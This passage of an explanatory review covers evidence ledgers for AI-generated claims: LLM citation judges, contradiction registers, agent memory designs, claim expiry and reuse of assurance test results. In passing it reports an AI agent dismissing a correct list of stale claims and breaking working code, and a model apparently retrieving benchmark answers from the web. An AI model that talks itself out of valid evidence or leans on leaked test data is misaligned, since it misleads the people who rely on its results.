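Leung and colleagues compared eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a report with planted errors. The models' F1 scores on factual support did not differ significantly. F1 combines the share of passed citations that are good with the share of good citations that pass. But the share of good citations wrongly rejected ranged from 18.3% to 47.0% across models. The models caught between about 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration, so their main fault was strictness. The test used one artificial report, and the models may behave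 differently on ordinary ones. If the same strictness affected *Cited but Not Verified*, which uses a similar checking method, its scores are too low.

An entry therefore needs the judge's name and version, the instructions it followed and the date. Here is how the evidence for C1 might look with these details added:

| Field | Entry for claim C1 (invented) |
|---|---|
| E1, passage | "Version 4.1 encrypts all stored data by default" |
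| E1, relation and kind | Supports C1 for version 4.1; extending this to all of version 4 is an inference |
| E2, record | Log of the version 4.2 test, listing unencrypted temporary files |
| E2, relation and kind | Counts against C1, on the assumption that temporary files are "stored data" |
| Sources not read | Vendor's documentation for version 4.2 (page unavailable) |
| Evidence state | Partly supported: version 4.1 only |
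| Judge | Model and version, version of the instructions, date, and the name of any human reviewer |

### The Evidence-Ledger Adjudication test

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct test of labelling claims in a ledger. They used 2,335 claims that other researchers had already labelled. AVeriTeC supplied 500 real-world claims with question-and-answer evidence, CLIMATE-FEVER supplied 1,535 climate claims, and SciFact supplied 300 scientific claims with abstracts. After conversion to the four labels, 900 claims were supported, 622 were contradicted, 621 lacked evidence and 192 had mixed evidence.

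The agent worked through the rows in 47 batches without seeing these labels. For each claim it recorded a relation, a confidence level, a short rationale and a flag that sends the claim back to its author unless the relation is "supports". Chen and colleagues compared the agent with three simple methods: calling every claim supported, applying rules about overlapping words, and using a statistical classifier based on word frequencies (TF-IDF).

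| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Problem claims flagged (of 1,435) | Supported claims flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "supports" | 0.385 | 0.139 | 0 | 0 |
| Word-overlap rules | 0.367 | 0.291 | 941 | 417 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.383 | 0.303 | 1,038 | 547 |
| Agent with evidence ledger | 0.676 | 0.601 | 1,270 | 295 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the four labels, so a method can't score well by ignoring the rare ones. The agent was compared with weak baselines: the word-frequency classifier, which the paper treats as the best method without an agent, is slightly less accurate than labeling every claim as supported.

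None of the comparison methods used the same language model without a ledger, so the improvement could come entirely from the model's ability to read. Simply asking the model for one of four labels might have worked as well. The paper also doesn't name the model, which makes the missing comparison harder for others to run. Since the three collections are public, the model may have seen some of the answers in training, and hiding the labels during the test would not prevent that. The result is reasonable evidence that a language model can label claims much better than word counting can, but it doesn't show whether keeping a ledger helps.

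The agent's accuracy was about 85% on both AVeriTeC and SciFact but 58.7% on CLIMATE-FEVER, where broad claims often require a judge to combine several sentences. Mixed evidence was by far the hardest label, and the agent identified only 44 of its 192 cases. The agent correctly labeled 974 of the 1,435 problem claims but flagged 1,270 for review, since a wrong problem label still triggers a flag. Because the flag was more reliable than the label, a ledger built this way could use the flag to direct a reviewer's attention and let the reviewer decide the exact label.

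### What a flag means when most claims are sound

In this test, 61% of the claims had a problem, and 81% of the flags were correct. Most documents meant for publication should contain a much smaller share of bad claims, so the flags would be correct much less often.

Suppose a text has 1,000 claims, of which 100 are bad, and the agent performs as it did in the test. It would flag 88.5% of the bad claims, or about 88. It would also flag 32.8% of the 900 good ones, or 295. Of roughly 383 flagged claims, only about 23% would be bad. In general, if p is the share of bad claims, r the share of bad claims that the agent flags and f the share of good claims that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

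pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If 2% of claims are bad, this falls to about 5%. The rates may not apply to ordinary documents, where errors could be easier or harder to spot than in fact-checking collections, but a low error rate would still have this effect.

The flags would still save work. A reviewer who checked only the flagged claims would read 38% of the text's claims and see most of the bad ones. About 12 of the 617 unflagged claims would be bad, an error rate of about 2%, compared with 10% across all claims. But a reviewer who finds that three in four flags are false alarms may start to dismiss them. For half the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the agent would have to flag only about 10% of good claims, less than a third of its rate in the test.

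## Recording evidence that conflicts

Chen and colleagues' agent had the most trouble with the label "mixed evidence". The label is awkward partly because it puts evidence for and against a claim on a single scale from "supported" to "contradicted", when a claim can have plenty of both.

Suppose a ledger scores support and counterevidence from 0 to 1 and stores only the difference. A claim with 0.9 on each side gets a score of 0, and so does a claim that nobody has looked into. A reader who sees the 0 can't tell whether someone needs to settle a dispute or start searching for evidence.

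### Four values instead of one scale

The logician Nuel Belnap proposed a remedy in 1977, for a computer that collects information from sources that may disagree. He treated two questions separately: has any source told the computer that a statement is true, and has any source told it that the statement is false? The two yes-or-no answers give four values. Here they are for a claim ledger, with claims about Library X as examples:

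| Supporting evidence? | Counterevidence? | Value | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Support only | "Version 4.1 encrypts stored data by default" (E1, the vendor's documentation) |
| No | Yes | Counterevidence only | "Version 4.2 leaves no unencrypted files" (E2, the test log) |
| Yes | Yes | Both | C1: "Library X version 4 encrypts stored data by default" |
| No | No | Neither | "Version 4.0 encrypts stored data by default" |

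"Both" means that there is evidence on file for and against C1, not that C1 is true and false at once. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that accepted two conflicting reports about encryption could prove anything. Belnap designed his logic to prevent this, so the conflict stays confined to encryption.

Where C1 is placed depends on what counts as support. E1 entails only the part of C1 that concerns version 4.1. If a supporting item had to entail the whole claim, C1 would move to "counterevidence only". Accepting partial support seems better here because it keeps the vendor's page in view, but the ledger has to state which rule it follows, or two people will file the same evidence under different values.

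The four values also ignore how strong the evidence is, so a forum comment turns a "no" into a "yes" just as a laboratory test does. Weighing the two sides numerically is a separate calculation. New evidence can only push a claim towards "both", and once there, the claim stays unless someone withdraws an item. A heavily studied claim will therefore probably end up at "both". Because this makes the value alone less informative over time, the ledger also needs a record of each conflict and what became of it.

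### What an entry in a contradiction register holds

A contradiction register gives each conflict its own entry, because a conflict involves at least two items and may affect several claims. A note on the claim would be simpler, but if the only note about the conflict between E1 and E2 were attached to C1, someone who opened another claim that relied on E1 would miss it.

Existing software varies in how much it records about a conflict. OpenRouter's *Contradiction*, a data type in a toolkit for developers who use several AI models, has a topic and a list of the models' stances on it. These can show a disagreement, but there is no field for whether anyone resolved it. docs.rs' *crtx-store 0.1.1*, the documentation of a small software package, describes a fuller record, with references to the two parties, the kind of conflict, a status, a note that interprets or resolves the conflict, and the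 dates the entry was created and last changed.

An entry's status in crtx-store can be "unresolved", "interpreted" or "resolved", and the software treats the first two as open. For example, an engineer might suggest that the vendor never counted temporary files as "stored data". That would explain the conflict over C1, but nobody has asked the vendor, so the entry should stay open.

A register for AI claims needs two more fields. Severity tells a reviewer which entries to open first. The name of whoever resolved the conflict matters because a vendor who closes a dispute about its own product deserves less trust than an outside tester. The Library X entry might look like this:

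| Field | Entry K1 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Parties | E1, documentation for version 4.1; E2, log of the version 4.2 test |
| Claims affected | C1, and C2 through it |
| Type | Not settled; probably scope or definition |
| Severity | High, because C2 depends on C1 |
| Status | Interpreted (still open) |
| Interpretation | The vendor may not count temporary files as "stored data" |
| Resolution | None |
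| Resolved by | Nobody |

E2 would appear as a defeater of C1 in the argument graphs that safety engineers use. Conflicts must also be on record before anyone can score a system on contradiction transparency, a proposed audit measure of how openly it reports them.

### Conflicts that turn out to be something else

Many apparent conflicts don't involve any disagreement about the facts, and each kind needs a different fix. It makes sense to start by ruling out the explanations that are easiest to check.

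An extraction error is the easiest cause of conflict to check, because a reviewer only has to reread the original sentence. For example, if the extractor dropped "by default" from a sentence about Library X, the shortened claim could conflict with a report about unusual settings even though the original sentence did not. The reviewer would then correct the claim and leave the evidence unchanged.

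A conflict over definitions takes a little longer to resolve. If the vendor's "stored data" turns out to exclude temporary files, someone should rewrite C1 to specify what it covers, then recheck C2, the claim that the product meets the storage requirement, because the requirement may include temporary files.

When two items conflict because they differ in scope, both are right, but about different things. For example, version 4.1 may encrypt everything while version 4.2 does not. Splitting C1 into one claim for each version removes the conflict, leaving one claim with only support and the other with only counterevidence. C1 as originally worded still fails, because it covered both versions.

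Supersession looks similar to contradiction but involves time. If the vendor fixes the fault and publishes a new test log, the new log replaces the old one as evidence about the current release, and the old log remains a correct record of what happened before the fix. docs.rs' *Crate claim_ledger* documents another ledger package, which keeps contradictions and supersessions as separate types of record, with separate receipts for resolving a contradiction and registering a supersession. A third package on docs.rs also lists "contradicts" and "supersedes" as different links. Filing every update as a contradiction leaves reviewers with many outdated conflicts to work through. Filing a contradiction as an update is probably worse, because the newest source is accepted simply for being newest and the dispute is closed without anyone having examined it.

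Any conflict that remains is a real disagreement that rewording can't resolve. For example, two tests of version 4.2 might use the same settings and the same definition of stored data, but only one finds unencrypted files. Someone has to find out which test went wrong.

### When a fact held and when the system learned it

Supersession is much easier to recognise if each entry includes both valid time and record time. Valid time is the period during which a fact holds in the world, and record time is the period during which the system holds that fact in its records. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) uses both in a design for the long-term memory of AI agents, though it calls record time "system time".

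Wang's example is a patient, Alice, whose medication the agent has recorded as penicillin, valid from March. On 15 April someone adds a record giving her medication as amoxicillin. With two kinds of date, a doctor can ask both what Alice was taking in March and what the agent had on record on 10 April, before the new record arrived. The second question matters if the agent gave bad advice on 10 April and someone has to work out why. There is some evidence that the distinction also helps with ordinary questions. Wang cites a memory system called TSM that gained 12.2 percentage points on two benchmarks by separating the date of a conversation from the date of the events it discusses.

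TOKI stores each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, such as Alice, medication, penicillin. Two facts contradict each other when they have the same subject and predicate but different objects, and their valid times overlap. If Alice stopped taking penicillin on the day she started amoxicillin, the two facts would record a change of treatment and would not contradict each other.

A program can apply this rule without a language model, but the rule can flag claims that don't conflict and miss claims that do. Patients can take two drugs at once, so Wang's example may not be a contradiction. The rule would also miss the conflict over Library X. E1 concerns stored data in version 4.1 and E2 concerns temporary files in version 4.2, so neither the subject nor the predicate matches.

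When TOKI finds a contradiction, it applies one of four operators, which Wang takes from the methods that existing systems already use:

- Last writer wins: keep amoxicillin, because it arrived later.
- Evidence-weighted merge: keep the fact with the higher recorded confidence.
- Await confirmation: wait for a clinician to choose.
- Per-rule policy: apply a rule set in advance, such as a hospital's list of approved drugs.

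Each operator comes with a statement of how strictly the database must separate people or programs that write at the same time. If the separation is too weak, one writer can unknowingly overwrite another's change. The losing fact goes into an audit row with the operator that rejected it, so an investigator can retrieve it later.

Ordinary queries return only the winner, however, so someone reading the agent's answer would not learn of the dispute. TOKI also has no state for a conflict that nobody can settle yet, apart from the wait for confirmation. That may suit an agent that needs one answer to act, but a claim ledger needs such a state because readers often have to decide what to do before the conflict is settled.

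### Three ways for agent memory to go wrong

Wang defines three anomalies that can occur when a memory system resolves conflicts. In **audit erasure**, nobody can recover the losing fact. In **belief-drift skew**, one process computes the agent's current belief while another changes the confidence values it is based on, so the stored belief no longer matches the evidence. In **replay inconsistency**, a language model judges the same conflict twice and picks different winners.

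Replay inconsistency follows from simple arithmetic. If the judge picks penicillin with probability p, two runs disagree when it picks penicillin and then amoxicillin, or the reverse, so the chance of disagreement is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

A judge that favours one side 90% of the time will contradict itself in 18% of repeated pairs. Wang measured contradiction rates in 30 test settings, and they differed from the predicted rates by 0.017 on average. In 17 of those settings, though, the judge always gave the same answer, which made the rate easy to predict.

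TOKI stores the judge's verdict with the inputs, model version and settings that produced it, and reads the stored verdict when the same case recurs. With this log, none of 245 repeated pairs disagreed, while five versions without it disagreed in about 17% to 20% of pairs on average. The log makes a verdict repeatable, which an auditor needs, but doesn't make it correct, so if the judge picked the wrong drug the first time, TOKI will return that drug again whenever the case recurs.

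Wang examined six existing memory systems and found at least one anomaly in each. Five of them (mem0 v2, mem0 v3, Graphiti, Letta and Zep) allowed audit erasure, and the evaluation Wang used for the sixth, MIRIX, did not cover audit erasure. Mem0 v3, Graphiti and MIRIX allowed replay inconsistency. A seventh system, WorldDB, avoided all three anomalies by not letting a language model resolve conflicts during writes to memory.

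The findings vary in strength. Wang observed audit erasure in the shipped code of four systems. The cases of replay inconsistency come from transcriptions of the systems' published logic or, for MIRIX, from another group's evaluation, not from running the shipped code. The test for audit erasure also favors TOKI, since a system fails if it lacks a versioned audit row, the feature TOKI adds.

TOKI is useful mainly for reconstructing a decision afterwards. It is less clear whether it improves an agent's answers. Adding the audit row raised accuracy by 86 percentage points on part of LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, but Wang chose that part to test what the audit row provides. Another large gain, from 4.8% to 54.0% on 1,444 LoCoMo questions, is relative to having no memory. Wang found no reliable difference between TOKI and mem0 v3, Graphiti or Zep on a sample of 50, and does not claim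 one.

### An agent that can't answer while a conflict is open

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Decision*, treat conflicts in almost the opposite way. Their agent, which answers questions about video, audio and web pages, keeps both sides of a conflict and may not answer until new evidence resolves it. Its ledger has four fields:

- U, the evidence that the agent still needs;
- F, the facts and calculations that the question requires;
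- E, the confirmed evidence with its sources;
- C, the unresolved conflicts, each with a type, a severity, a description and links to the evidence.

A language model acting as a critic compares each new observation with the ledger. A fixed program then makes the update, so the agent can't edit the ledger directly. The agent may answer when

ready = (U_b = ∅) ∧ complete(F) ∧ (C = ∅)

where U_b is the part of U that the answer depends on. In words, no essential evidence is missing, every required fact and calculation is in place, and no conflict is open.

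Ma and colleagues give a full record of one run with a conflict. The agent had to find the age difference, on the day of a Harry Potter film's premiere, between an actress in behind-the-scenes footage from the film and the actor who played the character a Toronto bar is named after. At step 11 it recorded a conflict because the end card in the footage gave only "November 2010" while web sources gave exact dates. It checked the card again and found no real conflict, because the card was only less precise.

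The subtitles contained a more serious disagreement, with one line crediting the role to Kenneth Branagh and another to David Tennant. The critic responded by rewriting one of the agent's open needs, and after two targeted checks it accepted Branagh. The final answer was correct. The example is somewhat weak support for the conflict field, since the entry in the trace was a false alarm and the agent handled the real dispute mainly through another field. Still, the rule that blocked the answer gave the agent time to settle both.

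On OmniGAIA, a benchmark of 360 questions, Omni-Decision scored 81.39% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answering directly, scored 79.44%, a difference of seven questions. However, Gemini's traces showed signs that it had retrieved benchmark data from the web. On WorldSense, which tests understanding of long videos without web access, Omni-Decision scored 65.0% and Gemini scored 65.5%.

The comparison between versions of the agent is more relevant to ledgers:

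| What the agent reads at each step | OmniGAIA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Evidence ledger | 81.39% |
| Rolling summary in ordinary prose | 68.33% |
| Full history of raw observations | 60.28% |

The version with the summary used the same models, critic and stopping rules, and its summary was no longer than the ledger's text. The 13-point gap is therefore decent evidence that a structured ledger works better than prose notes. Chen and colleagues' test had no such comparison. But Ma and colleagues removed the whole ledger, never the conflict field alone, so their test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from recording conflicts.

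Their analysis of failures doesn't settle this either, because it leaves out any errors that the conflict field prevented. Of 67 wrong answers, nine began with a missed conflict or with evidence that the critic accepted too easily, 27 with misread video, audio or images, and 22 with failed web searches.

### Forecasting notebooks and repeated news

In forecasting, newer evidence often supersedes older evidence that was not wrong, as when an April poll differs from one in March. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment in which agents forecast past events at a series of dates, seeing only the news available by each date. An agent may carry a "belief notebook" of dated evidence entries from one date to the next. Outdated entries stay on record, marked as superseded, so a reader can see why the agent gave a different forecast a month earlier. *AlphaBet*, which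 trains an agent in the same environment, has an optional notebook that treats outdated entries the same way.

So far the notebooks have saved money more reliably than they have improved forecasts. Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events and measured the error in their probabilities with the Brier score (lower is better). The notebook improved the score for six models and worsened it for six. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, which improved from 0.554 to 0.546 with the notebook. However, it also gave fewer unusable answers with the notebook, and the difference in score almost vanished on events where it gave usable forecasts both with and without one. Across five commercial models, the notebook cut the cost of a forecast by a median of 24%.

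AlphaBet's agent did slightly worse with its notebook (0.630) than without it (0.626; lower is better). The paper suggests this is because training rewarded each forecast separately, so the agent got no credit for notes that helped with later forecasts. None of these tests isolates the effect of the "superseded" mark, because they compare a whole notebook with a fresh start.

Duplicate news reports can make a conflict look more lopsided than it is. If ten websites repeat one agency report, a ledger might list ten items against a claim and one in its favour, when there is only one independent report on each side. Ye and colleagues removed articles from their archive that had the same web address as another article, the same headline within seven days, or nearly the same text. This removed about 6.9 million of 26.5 million articles.

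These filters can't detect when a journalist has reworded the agency's report, so an evidence entry should also name the original source where someone can identify it. The source note in AlphaBet's entries could hold that name. Reports that share an original source should then count as one item.

### Finding the conflicts

All of this assumes that someone has noticed the conflict. A ledger with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, or 19,900 pairs for 200 claims. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs would produce about 199 false conflicts. If the ledger contained 20 real conflicts and the detector caught 18, only about 8% of the entries in the register would be real. For half of them to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only roughly 0.09% of compatible pairs.

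The number of false conflicts grows with the square of the number of claims. A ledger with 2,000 claims has nearly two million pairs, so the same detector would produce about 20,000 false conflicts.

A program can make fewer comparisons by grouping claims on the same subject, as TOKI's rule does. If 200 claims fall into 40 groups of five, only 400 pairs remain, and a 1% error rate gives about four false alarms. But the program never compares claims in different groups, so it could miss a conflict such as the one between the vendor's documentation and the test log.

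Comparing pairs also misses conflicts that need three claims. Suppose a ledger contains these:

- The product uses Library X version 4.2 for all its storage.
- Library X version 4.2 leaves unencrypted temporary files.
- The product leaves no unencrypted files.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. Checking every group of three among 200 claims would take 1,313,400 comparisons. Recording which claims depend on which is more practical, because the program can use those records to choose which groups to check.

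Recent benchmarks suggest that language models handle conflicts poorly even when the relevant material is in front of them. Wang cites STALE, a set of 400 expert-validated scenarios, some with conflicts that are never stated explicitly. The best model scored 55.2%. Wang also cites BeliefShift, in which models from seven families left up to 42% of the contradictions between sessions unresolved. Both benchmarks test an agent's memory across conversations, which may be easier or harder than searching documents. Chen and colleagues tested the handling of documents more directly, and the result was worse. Their agent recognised 44 of 192 mixed cases, even though it didn't have to search for the evidence.

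### Keeping trivial conflicts from taking over

One objection is that a register will fill up with conflicts that don't matter, and the arithmetic above supports this. As with flagged claims, reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start closing entries unread, and one of those entries might be K1. The register would then be worse than none, because K1 would be marked "resolved" when nobody had checked it.

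Ranking conflicts by severity helps if severity reflects what would change if the other side is right. If the test of version 4.2 is right, C2 loses its support and the product may fail a requirement, so K1 belongs near the top. A conflict over the year the vendor was founded can wait. A program can partly estimate severity by counting the claims that depend on each side of the conflict. The estimate will be too low when the important consequence lies outside the ledger, such as a purchase someone made after reading the report.

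A program could keep many false alarms out of the main list by comparing versions and dates before it opens an entry. For example, it could treat "November 2010" and an exact date in that month as compatible. But if the program deletes the conflicts it rejects, it will eventually delete a real one and leave no record of it. It would be safer to move rejected conflicts to a second list, which a reviewer could sample occasionally to check for mistakes.

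The register also needs rules for closing entries. At a minimum, nobody should be able to close one without giving its type, a reason and a name. The rules must also cover conflicts that cannot be resolved. In Omni-Decision, every open conflict blocks an answer, whatever its severity, which would be unworkable for a long report. If the ledger repeatedly blocks its attempts to answer, the agent eventually returns its best guess, marked as forced. In one run, it could not read a station's name in an image and gave a wrong estimate of 4.8 kilometres for a distance, though the mark warned the reader that the answer was forced.

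A claim ledger could do something similar by setting a deadline, after which a named person must either withdraw the claim or publish it with the conflict beside it. None of the systems described here has been used to test whether such rules keep reviewers attentive, and it would be worth testing this before relying on them. K1 should not take long to resolve. Someone has to ask the vendor whether "stored data" includes temporary files, and the version 4.2 test has to be rerun with the default settings.

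## Setting the conditions under which a claim expires

Asking the vendor and rerunning the test would show whether claim C1, that Library X version 4 encrypts stored data by default, is right today, but not how long anyone can rely on the answer. A line in C1's entry therefore sets the claim to expire on any new release of Library X or 180 days after the last check, whichever comes first.

### Dates, changes and events

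An expiry condition can contain three kinds of trigger:

- **A date.** This needs no monitoring, but it has no connection to anything that happens in the world. If C1 became false the day after a check, the date alone would leave it in use for another 179 days.
- **A change in something the claim depends on.** A program can detect this by comparing digests, as *Assay* does for claims about code. It can only compare the items that someone has listed.
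- **A named event.** A security advisory about Library X could undermine C1 without altering any file in the ledger, so a person or a news feed has to report it.

C1 expires on a set date or when a new version is released, but not when its evidence changes. If the vendor rewrote the documentation page without releasing a new version, C1 would stay current until the 180 days ran out.

The date therefore also limits how long people rely on a claim after the other triggers miss a relevant change. If the change is equally likely to come on any day, they will rely on the claim for another 90 days on average before it expires at the 180-day limit.

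A claim can be stale but true, as C1 would be if version 4.3 came out yesterday and encrypts everything, or fresh but false, for example if whoever checked C1 last week misread the test log.

### Keeping freshness apart from evidence

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes a memory for AI coding agents that grades each fact separately for evidence and freshness. The evidence grade is "unknown", "partial" or "proven". Anything a language model proposes starts at "partial", and only an observation or a deterministic check can raise it to "proven". The freshness grade is "stale" if the content behind the fact has changed since the fact was recorded, and "fresh" otherwise.

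An answer that relies on several facts gets the lowest evidence grade among them, so one partial fact makes the whole answer partial. But if any fact is stale, the system refuses the query and lists what has changed, even if every fact was proven. Hsu and colleagues chose refusal over a warning because an agent that receives an answer with a caveat is likely to use it anyway.

In their example, a program looks up a base price rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80 in the same table. EA-Graph stores a digest of each entry rather than of the whole file, so when a new version of the source arrives with the base rate unchanged and the VIP rate missing, the claim about the base rate stays fresh. The claim about the VIP rate becomes stale, and EA-Graph marks it "unprovable" because nobody has a new value to check it against. The program keeps using 0.80, since losing the proof of a value is no reason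 to delete it. A ledger for documents could use the same label for a claim whose source page has changed and gone behind a paywall.

Storing a digest for each entry rather than each file greatly reduces false alarms. Hsu and colleagues built seven artificial codebases, each with 96 behaviours that had once matched a reference, and then changed the reference. Flagging every behaviour that used a changed file would have marked about 88 of the 96 as suspect, but only about 17 needed attention.

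They then asked agents to classify the 96 earlier claims as unaffected, affected or unprovable. Agents had EA-Graph's records, prose notes on where each behaviour had been checked, or no record. The table gives the median F1 score for finding the claims that no longer held.

| What the agent had | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| EA-Graph records | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Prose notes | 0.270 | 0.971 |
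| No record | 0.286 | 1.000 |

The prose notes did not detectably help Haiku. They recorded that someone had checked a behaviour and where, but not the content it was checked against. Sonnet often managed without records because it could work out the old values from the code the agent was maintaining. That was unusually easy in these small, tidy codebases, so the result for Sonnet may not carry over to real ones. The study ran each combination only once per codebase and did not test the lower evidence grades or the rule for combining them.

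Two of Haiku's sessions show the limits of such a record. In one, the agent received a correct list of stale claims, but convinced itself that most of them were not stale and scored 0.364. In the other, it labelled all 17 claims correctly but then broke the code, which went from passing 520 of 576 tests to passing none.

### Six conditions for reusing evidence

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, give the most exact definition of evidence that is still good. They consider an organisation that changes its AI system often and would prefer not to repeat every fairness, privacy and security test before each release. An earlier test result is valid for a new release only if it meets all six of these conditions:

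1. Someone authorised to sign results for that test signed it, and the signature is genuine.
2. The rules for the test are the same as when the result was produced. These rules cover its dependencies, its maximum age and who may sign.
3. The system's intended use, deployment setting and risk level are the same.
4. The result lists exactly the dependencies that the rules declare, and the digest of each one matches the version in the new release.
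5. The result is no older than the maximum age.
6. The result was a pass.

Events such as a change in the rules or a move to a new deployment trigger the second and third conditions. Each result is tied to the rules for its own test, so editing the privacy test's rules does not invalidate the fairness result. The fourth condition is a dependency trigger, and the fifth is a date.

A program called the gate checks these conditions before each release. A separate program, the planner, decides which tests to rerun, and the gate ignores its decisions. A faulty planner can therefore waste time or hold up a release, but it can't get a release approved on bad evidence.

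Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested the gate on nine faults, including a fairness result for an old dataset and a result copied from another deployment. The gate blocked eight. A simpler gate that mainly verified signatures blocked three, and a gate that trusted the planner blocked one.

The ninth fault got past all three gates. The definition of the groups compared in the fairness test had changed, but the rules did not list that definition as a dependency. The old result met all six conditions, although it came from a different test. In general, let D* be everything that can change a test's outcome and D the dependencies that its rules declare. Reuse is safe only if

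D* ⊆ D

which means that D contains everything in D*. The gate can compare every digest in D, but it has no way to discover what D leaves out.

### Undeclared dependencies in 714 pipelines

To find out how often this happens, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the history of 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that divides a machine-learning project into stages, such as preparing data and evaluating a model. DVC reruns a stage only when its definition, a declared dependency or a declared setting changes. The researchers compared what DVC would have rerun with what an analysis of the code suggested it should have rerun, across 38,083 commits (saved sets of changes).

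| Rule for rerunning stages | Stages rerun | Commits reusing a stale result: code and settings | Commits reusing a stale result: also counting the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared dependencies only (DVC's rule) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Also any code the stage imports | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also the software environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after a change that no stage declares | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

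DVC's rule saved a great deal of work, but 31% of the projects reused a stale result at least once. Stale results were most common in stages that evaluate a model, where they made up 4.9% of the results DVC would have reused, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. This matters because a ledger would cite evaluation results as evidence.

Most of the stale results were probably still correct. In a hand check of 40 cases, 36 involved a real undeclared dependency, but only 14 involved a change that would plausibly have altered the result. At that rate, about 1.2% of commits in the whole replay would involve such a change. The researchers tried to confirm this by rerunning 40 flagged stages before and after the change, but only three could be compared cleanly, and one of those gave a different output. The estimate therefore depends mainly on people reading the code.

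One of the 14 cases came from the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which publishes the software it uses to estimate home values. In January 2024, someone changed one line of the evaluation script so that estimated values had a minimum of 1 instead of a maximum of 1. The script uses those values to calculate how evenly the county assesses homes. DVC would have reused the old statistics because the project had not declared the script as a dependency. The maintainers declared their scripts as dependencies in August 2024. In the replay, stale reuse occurred in 83 of the 264 commits before that fix and in none of the 141 after it.

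The rates may differ inside companies, because many public projects are coursework or personal experiments, and most commits are never released. The code analysis also misses some dependencies, such as files whose names a program builds while running, so the true rate of stale reuse could be higher.

Spot checks can help to find what a list leaves out. If a team reruns a random share ρ of its reused tests, an undeclared dependency that affects n releases escapes detection with probability

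(1 − ρ)^n

When 10% of tests are rerun, an undeclared dependency that affects ten releases has about a 35% chance of going undetected. In the replay, rerunning 10% of tests and declaring each dependency they exposed removed at most 22% of the stale reuse, because new undeclared dependencies kept appearing. Declaring all imported code after the first discovery removed up to 55%, and declaring it from the start removed 87%. Spot checks are therefore more useful for showing that a dependency list is incomplete than for completing it.

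A claim written in prose has no imports, so a program can't find its dependencies by reading code. C1, for example, depends on what the vendor means by "stored data". Hsu and colleagues suggest building the list of dependencies in two independent ways and comparing the results. In one of their sessions, this exposed a shared function that nobody had listed. For a document, the ledger could compare the declared dependencies with the pages and definitions that the checker consulted.

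### Choosing a response to a change

Once a ledger detects a change, someone has to decide what to do. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes an Evidence Validity Register for this purpose. Each entry records the AI system's exact configuration during the test, including its model, prompts, tools, permissions and data. It also records the test conditions, date, owner and remaining uncertainty.

An entry has a review-by date and may have a later hard expiry, after which the evidence can't support the claim at all. It can also list invalidation triggers, and must do so when an error could do serious harm. Permission to operate the system can't outlast the hard expiry of any evidence it depends on.

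For each item of evidence, the entry lists the components it depends on and how important each one is. The response then depends on that importance and on the size of the change:

| Importance of the component | Patch (smallest) | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

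"Review" means that a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that the evidence can't support a new decision until someone reruns the test, though it can support an existing permission until a set deadline. If the evidence is "invalid", the claim goes back to "unresolved". In Srivastava's invented example, an agent that issues refunds gets a major model update, which invalidates only the evidence that depends critically on the model. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model is unaffected.

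An entry that declares no dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't cover an entry that lists four dependencies and omits a fifth. The table also doesn't account for the combined effect of many small patches, so Srivastava suggests organisations set their own limit on them. He presents the table as illustrative defaults and says nobody has empirically validated the framework.

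A more basic problem is that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The one-line Cook County edit turned a minimum into a maximum. The release of Library X version 5 would be a major change, but it would provide no evidence about whether version 4 encrypts stored data.

Aviation regulators deal with this differently. DO-330 is the standard for approving software tools that engineers use when they certify aircraft software. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises its treatment of earlier approvals, drawing on work by Pothon and colleagues:

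- If the tool, its requirements and its environment are all the same, the approval stands.
- If only the environment has changed, the approval stands provided that the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply.
- If the tool itself has changed, it needs a new approval. An impact analysis identifies which parts of the old one remain valid.

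Whether a change matters depends on its effect on the relationship between the tool's output and the purpose of the certification, not on its size. The approval lapses unless the applicant shows why it should not.

A ledger could adopt the same default. A change in a dependency would make the claim stale unless a named person recorded why the change didn't matter, and other people could then dispute the reason. Srivastava's table comes close for critical components, where even a patch requires a review. But a team that edits its prompts every day would have to write many reasons, and some would soon become a formality. Zietsman recommends the aviation default for the documents that instruct AI systems, but he offers it as an analogy and has not tested it.

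### Letting evidence decay gradually

A date or a change makes a claim stale at a single moment. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, instead let evidence lose weight gradually. Their system finds documents for a language model to use in its answers, and it gives each item of evidence a validity of

V = q × e^(−βt)

where q is the reliability of the source, from 0 to 1, t is the age of the item and β sets the speed of decay. An answer that uses several items is only as valid as the weakest of them. If that value falls below a chosen threshold, the system asks for newer data.

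Syed and colleagues give the example of a patient with two potassium readings, one from yesterday and one from six months ago. They do not calculate the validity of either reading or state the unit of time for β. Assuming a fully reliable source and a β of 0.05 per day, yesterday's reading has a validity of e^(−0.05), or 0.95, and the reading from 180 days ago has a validity of e^(−9), or about 0.0001. With a β of 0.001 per day, the old reading would still have a validity of 0.84, so the result depends heavily on the choice of β.

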